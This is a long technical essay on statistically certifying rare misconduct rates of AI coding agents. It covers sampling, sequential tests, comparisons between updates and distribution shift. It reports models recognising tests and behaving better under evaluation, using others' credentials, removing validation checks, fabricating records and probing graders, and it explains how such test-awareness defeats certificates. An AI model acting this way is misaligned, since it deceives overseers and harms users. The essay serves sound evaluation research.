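A very small chance of selection causes a similar problem. Suppose the judge assigns such low failure probabilities to the unflagged transcripts that each has a one in 2,000 chance of being graded. In about 99.5% of samples, graders see none of the ten failures the judge missed, and the estimate is around 0.2%. In the rest, a single missed failure counts as 2,000 and the estimate jumps to around 10%. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is right on average.

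Importance sampling draws more of the outputs that are likely to fail and then reweights them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that where the sampling covered the real failures worst, estimates fell far below the directly counted rate, or far above it when one rare failure appeared and dominated the result. Before grading, an evaluator can check how much a single failure could add to the estimate by dividing the largest weight by the number of transcripts. With 20,000 transcripts, one failure with a weight of 200 adds one percentage point, which is as large as the threshold itself.

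Overconfident judges make such extreme weights more likely. In one AttributedQA system, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its highest-scoring stratum, so the allocation rule cut that stratum from 25 human grades to five. People accepted only 77% of those answers, and this was the system whose error rose by 71.7%. When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error increased in 26 of 27 tests. Making the probabilities more moderate reduced it in 20.

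Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address this problem by mixing active and uniform sampling. They estimate the judge's errors, set limits on how wrong those estimates could be, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance within those limits. In a survey on presidential approval with poor uncertainty scores, ordinary active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both. Their proof that the mixture is never worse applies to large samples and requires good estimates of the judge's errors. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a selection rule that changes only gradually with the uncertainty score.

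Changing the judge after seeing the grades can lower the estimated failure rate even though the agent has not changed. In the 1,000-grade example, one unflagged failure raises the estimate to 0.32%. If the developer then adjusts the judge to flag that transcript and recalculates the strata, the transcript's weight falls from 24.9 to 1.9 and the estimate drops to about 0.21%. The adjusted judge will seem to miss almost nothing among the graded transcripts but will miss more in a fresh sample. The evaluator therefore has to settle both the judge and the strata before grading begins.

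Using early grades to choose the split can also distort the result. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the grades as a pilot to allocate the rest, then averaged all the grades within each stratum. On AttributedQA, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Combining the grades in a way that removed the bias raised this only to between 85% and 93%, because the estimated variance was usually too small. An evaluator can't see this shortfall in a single evaluation, but can detect it by running the whole procedure many times on transcripts that people have already graded in full, or avoid it by fixing the split in advance.

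Some methods choose a subset without assigning selection probabilities. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to that agreement on the full dataset. People then grade only that subset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of human grades needed by 32.5%, but it gave the better estimate in only 53.8% of trials.

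Unell and colleagues deliberately accept bias to reduce the error, which may be reasonable when choosing a judge. A certificate can't use such a subset, because without selection probabilities the evaluator can't calculate the weights or the risk of a false certificate. Suppose an evaluator picked the 299 transcripts with the most typical judge scores, all of them unflagged. An agent at the 1% threshold whose judge catches 80% of failures would have 40 failures among its unflagged transcripts. If the chosen transcripts were otherwise like a random draw from that group, the agent would pass 54% of the time instead of 5%. When it passed, the graded sample would contain no failures, so the evaluator would need a separate random sample to discover the problem.

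## Stopping early, certifying many behaviours and re-certifying after an update

The error calculations so far cover a single test of one behaviour in one version of the agent, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. In practice, evaluators look at grades as they come in, check for many kinds of misconduct and receive a new version every few weeks. Each of these gives an unsafe agent more chances to pass.

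### Repeated attempts and early looks

If the evaluator draws a fresh sample after each refusal to certify, an agent at the 1% threshold has up to a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one of five 95% tests. With twenty tests, the chance is up to 64%. The chance is also up to 23% if the developer hires five evaluators and publishes only the favourable result.

Adding to the same sample raises the risk more slowly. Suppose the evaluator grades 299 transcripts and certifies if there are no failures. Otherwise they continue to 473 transcripts and certify if there is at most one failure, then to 628 allowing two, 773 allowing three and 913 allowing four. Each check is a valid 95% test on its own, but an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes at least one of them about 12% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*,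 point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

If the evaluator divides the 5% between five planned samples, each gets 1% and needs 459 clean transcripts.

Stopping early to refuse a certificate is always safe. The 773-transcript plan allows three failures, so the certificate can be refused at the fourth without grading the rest. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs reaches its fourth failure after 80 transcripts on average.

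### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that remains valid if the evaluator checks after every observation. It compares how well two failure rates explain the grades so far. For the coding agent, these can be the threshold of 1% and the 0.25% that the developer hopes for. After n transcripts with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

(0.0025 / 0.01)ᵏ × (0.9975 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

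The ratio starts at 1. Each acceptable transcript multiplies it by about 1.0076, and each failure divides it by four. The evaluator certifies when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for 95% confidence.

Suppose the first 199 transcripts are acceptable, which raises the ratio to 4.49. The 200th is a failure and reduces the ratio to 1.12, close to where it started. If the next 382 are all acceptable, the ratio reaches 20 at transcript 582 and the evaluator certifies the agent.

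| Failures so far | Transcripts needed with one check at the end | Transcripts needed with a check after every grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 397 |
| 1 | 473 | 582 |
| 2 | 628 | 767 |
| 3 | 773 | 951 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,136 |

For an agent at exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0076 + 0.01 × 0.25, which equals 1, so the ratio does not grow on average. Ville's inequality shows that such a ratio has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the evaluator continues. The agent would pass by transcript 1,136 about 4.4% of the time, compared with 12% when the evaluator used five unadjusted tests.

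If the evaluator gives up after 1,136 transcripts, the agent in the example has an 88% chance of certification and needs about 670 grades on average. The fixed plan of 773 transcripts has almost the same power, so stopping early saves about one grade in eight. *AgentAssay*, which uses Wald's test to detect drops in an agent's success rate, reports 78% fewer trials. The saving can't be nearly as large for a 1% certificate, because even a flawless agent has to produce 397 clean transcripts.

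The saving also depends on choosing a suitable second rate. If the agent fails in 0.5% of runs, a test set up for 0.25% would take about 5,200 grades on average to certify it, because failures keep undoing progress towards the certificate. A test set up for 0.5% would take about 1,940, but it would need 595 to certify an agent that never fails. A poor choice lengthens the test but doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate.

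### Testing as a bet

Statisticians now describe Wald's test as one of many possible bets against the claim that the agent is unsafe. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each grade that the transcript will be acceptable, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 1%. Each grade then multiplies the capital by

1 + λ × (0.01 − Y)

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the agent really fails in 1% of runs or more, no betting strategy makes money on average. An evaluator who turns 1 into 20 therefore has good evidence that the agent is safer than that.

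Wald's test for 0.25% corresponds to a λ of about 0.76. The largest bet allowed, 1/0.99, wins slightly more on each acceptable transcript but loses everything at the first failure. With that bet, the evaluator's wealth reaches 20 after 299 acceptable transcripts in a row, so the zero-failure rule is equivalent to always betting everything.

The capital is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator may change the size of the bet after every transcript, for instance by betting less after two early failures, as long as they choose it before seeing the next grade. They can therefore start without a good guess of the failure rate.

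An evaluator certifying an average failure rate can stop at any time, but still has to put the transcripts in random order before grading and follow that order. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who instead search for weak spots, choosing each case in light of earlier results and often grading only 10 to 50 cases. Using e-values, these auditors sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations, but it concerns one of two other claims. The first is that the system performs well enough in every sizeable subgroup of inputs. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually find a subgroup where it does not. Rejecting the second claim shows that the system is robust only if the search would find any weak subgroup that exists.

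Betting also lets the evaluator publish an updated bound on the failure rate after each day of grading. The evaluator places a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the capital has never reached 20. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability they all contain the true rate.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with language-model judges that help decide which items people should grade. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human grades to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An interval that wide is useful for preference rates near 50%, but of little use for a 1% threshold.

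### The price of continuous checking

Because the evaluator doesn't know the distance between the true rate and the threshold, *Cer-Eval* grades items one at a time until the interval is narrow enough. With the logarithmic terms written out, the number of items that Wang and colleagues prove necessary is of the order

(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

where ε is the margin and δ the allowed error. They also give an algorithm that achieves this order.

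The second term in the numerator is the price of not knowing the margin in advance. It grows extremely slowly. At 95% confidence the first term is 3.0, and the second is 1.5 for a margin of one percentage point and 2.2 for a margin of 0.01 points. But these figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. The simplest algorithm in the paper uses the interval

observed average ± √((2·ln(log n + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

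and needs roughly 100,000 items for a margin of one point. Hoeffding's inequality with a single check at the end needs 18,445.

*Cer-Eval* reduces the number of items to grade by dividing them into groups with similar scores. After each grade, it updates the groups and draws the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues compared it with grading every item, using GPT-4o on three benchmarks. With a margin 1.5 times as wide as the full dataset would give, it used 30% to 40% fewer items on MMLU and MATH, but only 10% fewer on AlpacaEval, which compares chatbot answers. With the same margin as the full dataset, it used 5% to 10% fewer items on MMLU and MATH.

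This comparison makes the method look better than it is. An evaluator who knew from the start that 1.5 times the full dataset's margin was enough could grade a random 44% of the items and save 56%, by the same formula that gives the full dataset's margin. *Cer-Eval* is therefore most useful when the evaluator doesn't know the required margin. Its intervals contained the full-dataset average in every trial, which suggests they are wider than necessary.

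### Adding judge scores to a sequential test

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, combine early stopping with the idea behind prediction-powered inference. The judge scores each transcript, and a person grades it with a known probability π. The capital is then multiplied by

e(judge) + [e(human) − e(judge)] × ξ / π

where e(judge) is what the bet would pay if the judge's score were correct, e(human) is what it pays under the human grade, and ξ is 1 if a person graded the transcript and 0 if not. On average this equals the payment under the human grade, so a bad judge can't make the test invalid.

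The developer may retrain the judge on all the grades so far, which the earlier prediction-powered methods don't allow. This is possible because the judge scores each new transcript before anyone grades it.

The formula works only if the capital can't become negative, so π must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest amounts by which the original bet can multiply the capital. With Wald's bet for the coding agent, a is 0.25 and b is 1.0076, so people would have to grade at least 75% of the transcripts. The evaluator can lower that share by making smaller bets. For people to grade only 2%, λ must be no more than about 0.02, and the capital then takes about 15,000 transcripts to reach 20 even if neither the judge nor the graders find a failure. People would grade about 300 of those, practically the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

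When an agent does fail occasionally, the number of human grades needed depends on how the evaluator uses the judge's flags. Wald's test without a stopping limit takes about 740 grades on average to certify the agent in the example. If the evaluator bets as though every flag were a failure, the average rises to about 1,500, because most flags are false alarms. If the evaluator instead treats a flag as a 10% chance of failure, which is correct for this judge, the average is about 680. That is 8% fewer than Wald's test, about the same saving as the judge provides in a fixed random sample.

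Csillag and colleagues report much larger savings on other tasks. In one experiment they monitored a model that identifies types of forest, with correct labels for only about 0.5% of cases, and tested whether its error rate had risen more than five percentage points above its earlier level. When they gradually corrupted the data, their method raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used the same labels without predictions. A test that treated the predictions as correct labels raised the alarm before the error rate had passed the limit. A five-point rise is much easier to detect than the difference between 0.25% and 1%.

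### Certifying 20 behaviours

A developer may want certificates for 20 behaviours, such as exceeding the authorised scope, leaking credentials and falsifying test results. Graders can check each transcript for all 20. But if the evaluator tests each behaviour at 95% confidence, all 20 rates are at the threshold and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false certificate is 64%.

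A Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 20 behaviours, each gets 5% / 20, or 0.25%, and the zero-failure rule requires 597 clean transcripts instead of 299. The probability of any false certificate is at most 5%, whether or not the behaviours tend to occur together. The number of transcripts only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. However, power falls, and a behaviour with a true rate of 0.25% is certified 22% of the time, compared with 47% for a single test of 299 transcripts.

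The developer may instead want one certificate saying that all 20 rates are below 1%. This needs no correction for running 20 tests, because the evaluator issues the certificate only if all 20 behaviours pass. If the claim is false, at least one behaviour has a rate of 1% or more. That behaviour would pass its own test at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other 19 to pass as well can only lower the chance of a false certificate.

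If the evaluator grades 299 transcripts and finds no failure of any kind, the single certificate is valid, and so is the stronger claim that fewer than 1% of runs show any of the 20 behaviours. But if three behaviours appear and the evaluator certifies the other 17, those 17 certificates need the correction, because the evaluator chose which claims to make after seeing the grades, and each of the 20 behaviours had its own chance of passing by luck.

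The single certificate is much harder to obtain. If each of the 20 behaviours occurs independently in 0.25% of runs, the probability that 299 transcripts contain none of them is about one in three million. At 0.01% each, it is 55%. If the test instead used about 1,570 transcripts and allowed up to nine failures of each kind, an agent with all 20 rates at 0.25% would pass more than 85% of the time. The developer should decide before grading whether a partial result would be useful. If the agent can't be released unless every behaviour passes, the single certificate is the right one.

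### Comparing an updated system with the old one

A certificate covers only the version that produced the transcripts. After an update, the evaluator can grade a fresh sample from the new version or try to show that the new version is not much worse than the old one. If the old version's failure rate is below 0.5% and the update adds less than 0.5 percentage points, the new rate is below 1%. The error probabilities allowed for these two claims also add up.

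Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a test on the observation that an update can change the error rate only on inputs where the two versions give different outputs. If they agree on 99.5% of inputs, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.5 points. The test runs both versions on the same inputs and has two stages:

1. It estimates the disagreement rate, ρ, which takes no human grades. If the upper bound on ρ is below the tolerated worsening, ε, the update passes.
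2. Otherwise, people grade a random sample of the disagreements. A confidence sequence tracks the change in the error rate and stops when it is clearly below ε or clearly above zero.

The second stage needs on the order of ρ²/ε² human grades, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ρ is the share of inputs on which the two versions' outputs differ, not a correlation as before, and ε is the tolerance. The difference between the versions' errors has a variance of at most ρ, so measuring it to within ε takes about ρ/ε² inputs, and people grade only a share ρ of those. With 5% disagreement and a tolerance of one percentage point, ρ²/ε² is 25, while grading every sampled input would take ρ/ε², which is 500. Balachandran also proves that every valid method needs at least on the order of ρ²/ε² grades.

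The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new classifiers, including small language models trained to classify text. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates finished without a human grade. The ones with too much disagreement for the first stage needed a median of 327 grades, compared with 2,906 for grading every sampled input. The test detected 651 of the 660 cases in which accuracy had dropped by at least two points. But at the one-point tolerance, the number of grades grew in proportion to ρ rather than ρ², because of a further term that dominates when disagreement is low. By the measured trend, 5% disagreement takes about 1,000 grades, far more than the simple formula gives.

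### Why agents are harder to compare

Two versions of a classifier often give the same answer, but two agent transcripts almost never match. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, even at temperature zero. If the evaluator counts every difference in the text, ρ is close to 1 and people have to grade nearly every transcript. Balachandran explicitly excludes open-ended outputs that need a judgement of quality.

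An evaluator could compare only the parts of each run that affect the grade. For the coding agent, software could list the files the agent deleted, the credentials it used and the servers it contacted in each run. If two runs have the same list, and the definition of failure depends only on that list, they must get the same grade. This requires a strict definition of failure, because the same deletion may be authorised in a run where the agent asked for permission first and unauthorised in one where it didn't.

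Even then, many differences would have nothing to do with the update. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third. The evaluator should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often the results differ. If the extracted lists differ in 40% of pairs, then using Balachandran's median of 2,906 as a rough guide, people would still have to grade nearly 1,200 pairs with a tolerance of one point, the size of the whole threshold. Certifying the new version from scratch takes 773 transcripts, so comparing the versions would be more work.

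The method is better suited to updating the judge, which gives a yes or no for every recorded transcript. If a new judge's verdicts differ from the old one's on 100 of the 20,000 transcripts, people can grade those 100 and learn exactly whether the new judge makes more or fewer errors.

Cheaper signals can show that an agent has changed. *AgentAssay* condenses each transcript into a list of numbers describing features such as tool use, and reports that this method detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail grades detected none. But a change in tool use may be harmless, so evaluators can use such a signal to decide when to test again, though they still need to run the test.

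### A series of updates

If a developer submits ten unsafe versions in turn and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability of at least one false certificate is 40%. Balachandran proposes a single error budget for the whole series, with each version's share proportional to 1/k², where k is its position. The shares never add up to more than the budget, however many versions follow. With a budget of 5%, the first version gets about 3% and needs 348 clean transcripts under the zero-failure rule, while the tenth gets 0.03% and needs 806.

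The budget limits false verdicts, but small permitted changes can still add up. If ten updates each correctly pass a test that tolerates a worsening of 0.1 points, the failure rate may have risen by almost a full point. An evaluator who relies on comparisons should therefore compare every new version with the originally certified version, not its immediate predecessor. Fresh certificates don't have this problem, because every version must meet the same 1% threshold.

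## When test results carry over to deployment

Every number so far rests on the assumption that the graded transcripts and the agent's future transcripts come from the same distribution. If an evaluator sorts the agent's runs into types of situation, its failure rate is

Σ pᵢ·rᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs in situation i and rᵢ the agent's failure rate there. A test result carries over to deployment if these shares and rates stay the same. New customers change the shares, and attackers seek out the situations with the highest rates. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which changes the rates themselves. Grading more transcripts helps with some of these problems and does nothing for others.

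### Changed use

Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 records are ordinary coding tasks with 18 failures (0.1%), and the other 2,000 are infrastructure tasks, such as changes to servers and databases, with 32 failures (1.6%). The overall failure rate is 0.25%. If infrastructure tasks grow to half of all runs, the overall rate rises to 0.85%, although the agent has not changed. If they exceed 60% of runs, the overall rate is above the 1% threshold.

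An evaluator who knows the new mix of tasks can reweight the old grades. The weight for each type of task is its share in deployment divided by its share in the records. If infrastructure tasks make up half of the new runs, each infrastructure task in the records counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each ordinary task counts 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times. The weighted total is 5 × 32 + 0.56 × 18 = 170 failures in 20,000, which gives the correct rate of 0.85%.

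Weights can't correct a sample without failures, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Consider an agent that fails in 2% of infrastructure tasks and nowhere else. Under the new mix its failure rate is exactly 1%, but 299 transcripts drawn at random from the old records contain only about 30 infrastructure tasks, and the agent passes 55% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by dividing the threshold by the largest weight, which gives 0.2% and requires 1,497 clean transcripts. But 299 are enough if the evaluator draws the sample in the new proportions, choosing the type of each transcript at random with equal chances.

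More transcripts also help if the evaluator can't predict the new mix of tasks. The same 1,497 clean transcripts support a 1% certificate for any mix in which no type of task is more than five times as common as in the records. The developer can monitor that condition after release without human grading.

All of this assumes that the agent's failure rate within each type of task stays the same. Reweighting also fails for situations missing from the records, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose 2% of deployed runs give the agent access to a payment system that it never had in the records. The old transcripts contain no evidence about those runs, so the agent could fail in every one of them, for an overall rate of at least 2%. If such runs made up only 0.5% of the total, the evaluator could count them all as failures and certify the rest at about 0.5%, which takes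 595 clean transcripts. At 1% or more, no number of old transcripts is enough, and people have to grade runs from the new situation. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of grassy fields. It may fail on cows standing on sand, and testing it on more fields would not reveal this.

### Users who search for failures

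A failure rate is an average over the prompts that users send, so it can be low even if some prompts always cause a failure. Suppose one task description in 1,000 makes the agent exceed its scope every time and the others never do. The failure rate is 0.1%, and the agent passes the 299-transcript rule 74% of the time. When it passes, the certificate is correct. But a user who finds one of the bad descriptions can make the agent fail whenever they like and show others how to do it.

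An attacker can succeed just by trying many times. If each independent attempt succeeds at the example agent's rate of 0.25%, an attacker has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,000.

Ordinary use also produces many failures if there is enough of it. A failure rate of 0.25% means about 2,500 failures per million runs, and even a rate of 0.01% means 100. If a single failure could do serious damage, the threshold has to be so low that counting clean transcripts isn't feasible.

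An evaluator who grades more random transcripts can certify a lower average failure rate but learns little about the worst prompt, which someone has to look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that do this search with a large computing budget. They change the task or the environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Like other red-team results, these findings don't give a failure rate.

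An evaluator who wants a rate for attacks can count attackers instead of prompts. If 30 people drawn at random from a defined group each have one day to break the agent and none succeeds, the exact bound supports the claim that fewer than 9.5% of such people would succeed in a day. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 people, again with no successes. The claim would not cover attackers with more time or skill, or tricks invented later.

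### Agents that recognise tests

An agent that behaves well because it knows it is in a test makes the sample look better than its real use. In the simplest model, the agent recognises a share g of its tests and never fails in those. In the rest it fails as often as in deployment. An agent at the threshold t then fails in a share t(1 − g) of its tests, and the zero-failure rule becomes

(1 − t(1 − g))ⁿ ≤ α

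| Share of tests recognised | Clean transcripts for a 1% threshold | Risk of a false certificate with 299 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | 5% |
| 50% | 598 | 22% |
| 90% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 99% | 29,956 | 97% |
| 100% | No number is enough | 100% |

Recognition has the same effect as graders who miss failures, and the two combine. With 90% recognition and a grader sensitivity of 0.8, the evaluator needs 3,744 clean transcripts. At 100% recognition, every test is clean however the agent behaves in deployment. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist says a deceptive model might have produced the same safety test results that Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card, but strongly doubts that Claude 4 Opus is deceptive.

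The figures in the table depend on several assumptions:

- The evaluator knows g, or at least an upper limit for it. If the agent recognises 95% of tests and the evaluator assumes 90%, the risk of a false certificate with 2,995 transcripts is 22%.

- Recognition is unrelated to temptation. In practice, an obstacle that someone has staged to provoke a failure may be the most artificial part of a test. If the agent recognises 99% of the tests in which it would otherwise fail, the evaluator needs 29,956 clean transcripts, even if it recognises only 90% of tests overall.

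- The agent never mistakes real work for a test. If it does, it also behaves well in those runs, and the gap narrows. With 80% of tests recognised and 20% of real runs mistaken for tests, the requirement falls from 1,497 clean transcripts to 1,197.

- Recognition always improves behaviour. Experiments give conflicting evidence on this.

### How often models recognise tests

To measure how often a model recognises a test, researchers often read the reasoning it writes before it acts and count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

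*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how quickly such remarks became common. Hobbhahn's group, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. It first saw spontaneous remarks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1% or 2% of cases. In joint work with OpenAI in September 2025, it reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour became more frequent when researchers removed the awareness and less frequent when they added it, which fits the simple model. If models wrote a remark every time they recognised a test, the rise from 2% to 20.6% would increase the required sample only from 305 transcripts to 376.

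OpenAI later found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

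The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, ignoring a warning looked like the right answer, and it succeeded in only 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that this was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. The test cases were only approximately matched to the real ones, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

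A test that models misread in this way overstates their failure rate, so it would deny certificates to good agents without adding false certificates. But the evaluator can't assume the error will always be in this safer direction, because the direction depends on what the agent guesses about each test. The study also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer rank models even when its failure rates are wrong, but certifying a model requires an accurate rate.

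METR (2026), an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report, but its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness might have weakened. The assessment had also missed some minor instances of misaligned behaviour, so METR thought it could have missed others.

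Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Nobody has a reliable upper limit for g, so an evaluator can't use data to choose a row of the table. A certificate that relies on recognisable tests needs other evidence that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

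### Testing on real and replayed work

The 20,000 transcripts in the running example are records of the agent at work, so there was no test to recognise. If the agent sometimes mistook real work for a test, that was part of its behaviour in use and the sample reflects it. The main advantage of deployment logs over staged scenarios is that an evaluator can use them to certify the agent directly, without estimating g.

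However, the logs exist only after some deployment, and they cover only the version that produced them. They also record the agent with its safeguards on, so if a permission check blocks a forbidden command, they don't show what the agent would have done next without the block. OpenAI also notes that its internal logs reflect how its own researchers work, so findings from them may not apply elsewhere.

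A developer can test an unreleased model by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keeps the opening of each one and has the new model continue from there. This is meant to cover more kinds of use, match how often each occurs in real use and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

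Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and servers. A new agent may issue a command that the old one never tried, so the log has no response to it. OpenAI has a second language model invent the response, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls. An inconsistency in an invented response can reveal the simulation to the agent. According to a comment on the forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when the simulation didn't involve invented tool responses, models showed less awareness of tests in simulation than in real deployment. The commenter's explanation is that tool errors and other surprises during real work also make models suspect a test.

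Even perfectly replayed conversations differ slightly from future ones. Each replay begins with the old model's answers and users' replies to them. In deployment, the new model would also write the earlier answers, and users might react differently. A sample of 299 clean replays therefore supports a claim about how the new model continues past conversations. Extending that claim to future use requires assuming that this difference doesn't matter, which the developer can check by grading real logs soon after release.

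In a related approach, Anthropic starts test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It still plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside these tests.

### Can samples show how a model behaves elsewhere?

Some researchers doubt that samples of behaviour can support conclusions about behaviour that nobody has seen. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), giving his own views in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says we should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Even if a model's average error is low on 100 random inputs, he would not assume that it is low overall. He argues that training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

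ARC wants to estimate how often a model fails by analysing its weights instead of sampling its outputs. It calls this a mechanistic estimate. For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 do. Sampling would put the share at about 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely and that one number carries no information about another. The 1,000 results then correct the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so it stays at almost exactly 50%. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate may be very poor. ARC hopes that some structure always explains the error and that researchers can build it into the estimator.

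In the best case, the method could estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never occurred in testing. So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks, averaged over random weights. Trained models have structure that random weights lack, and ARC acknowledges in the post that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of using such structure to improve an estimate.

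The argument is weaker against a random sample of the agent's real runs. Because the transcripts are chosen at random, the agent can't steer its failures away from the ones people read, however training shaped its weights. The argument is stronger when failures are too rare to appear in any sample people could feasibly grade, or when the agent waits for a situation that the records don't contain. ARC's method would also need samples of a different kind. According to the post, no analysis of a model can determine how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so a change in how people use the model would remain a problem.

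*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a proof that finite evidence can't certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. A procedure that runs in a reasonable time can examine only finitely many inputs. For any such set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on it, one aligned and the other not, so the procedure must give both the same verdict. A procedure that never certifies a misaligned system must therefore reject the aligned one too. The paper's second theorem is that, for common neural networks, deciding whether such a property holds over all inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

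Agarwal's own example shows why the word "never" matters. A simple classifier receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a cut-off. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so a cut-off of 0.04 is acceptable and 0.06 is not. Classifiers with these two cut-offs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier who only queries inputs outside this interval can't tell them apart. But a verifier who draws inputs at random will hit the interval 2% of the time. With 149 random inputs, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands there, which is enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

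The theorem shows that a reasonably fast procedure that never issues a false certificate must reject some aligned systems. It doesn't rule out a statistical certificate, which has a stated risk of being false. Agarwal exempts claims about a fixed, finite set of tests but considers them of little value, because a system could pass those tests and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. A certificate based on random sampling covers the whole population of runs that the evaluator sampled from, including those nobody read, but nothing outside it.

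### Sampling requirements as well as transcripts

An evaluator who certifies 20 behaviours learns nothing about a twenty-first that nobody thought to test. *Alignment via Generalization*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, treats this as a sampling problem too, describing what people want from a system as a large population of requirements. Each requirement has its own way of scoring a run, distribution of situations and acceptable average score, where lower is better. A self-driving car might have one requirement to drive like a human on ordinary roads and another to avoid rare hazards. Good results on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions, and the hazard requirement can carry substantial weight however rarely hazards occur.

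The evaluator draws n requirements at random, tests the system on k fresh examples for each and certifies only if it passes them all. The certificate limits the share of requirements that the system violates by more than a margin γ. To show that this share is at most ε, with a false certificate probability of at most δ, it is enough to take

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2·ln(1/δ) / ε

rounded up to whole numbers. With k examples, the test catches any violation larger than γ at least half the time. If more than a share ε of requirements have such violations, each randomly drawn requirement therefore reveals one with a probability of more than ε/2, and n draws are enough to make a completely clean result improbable.

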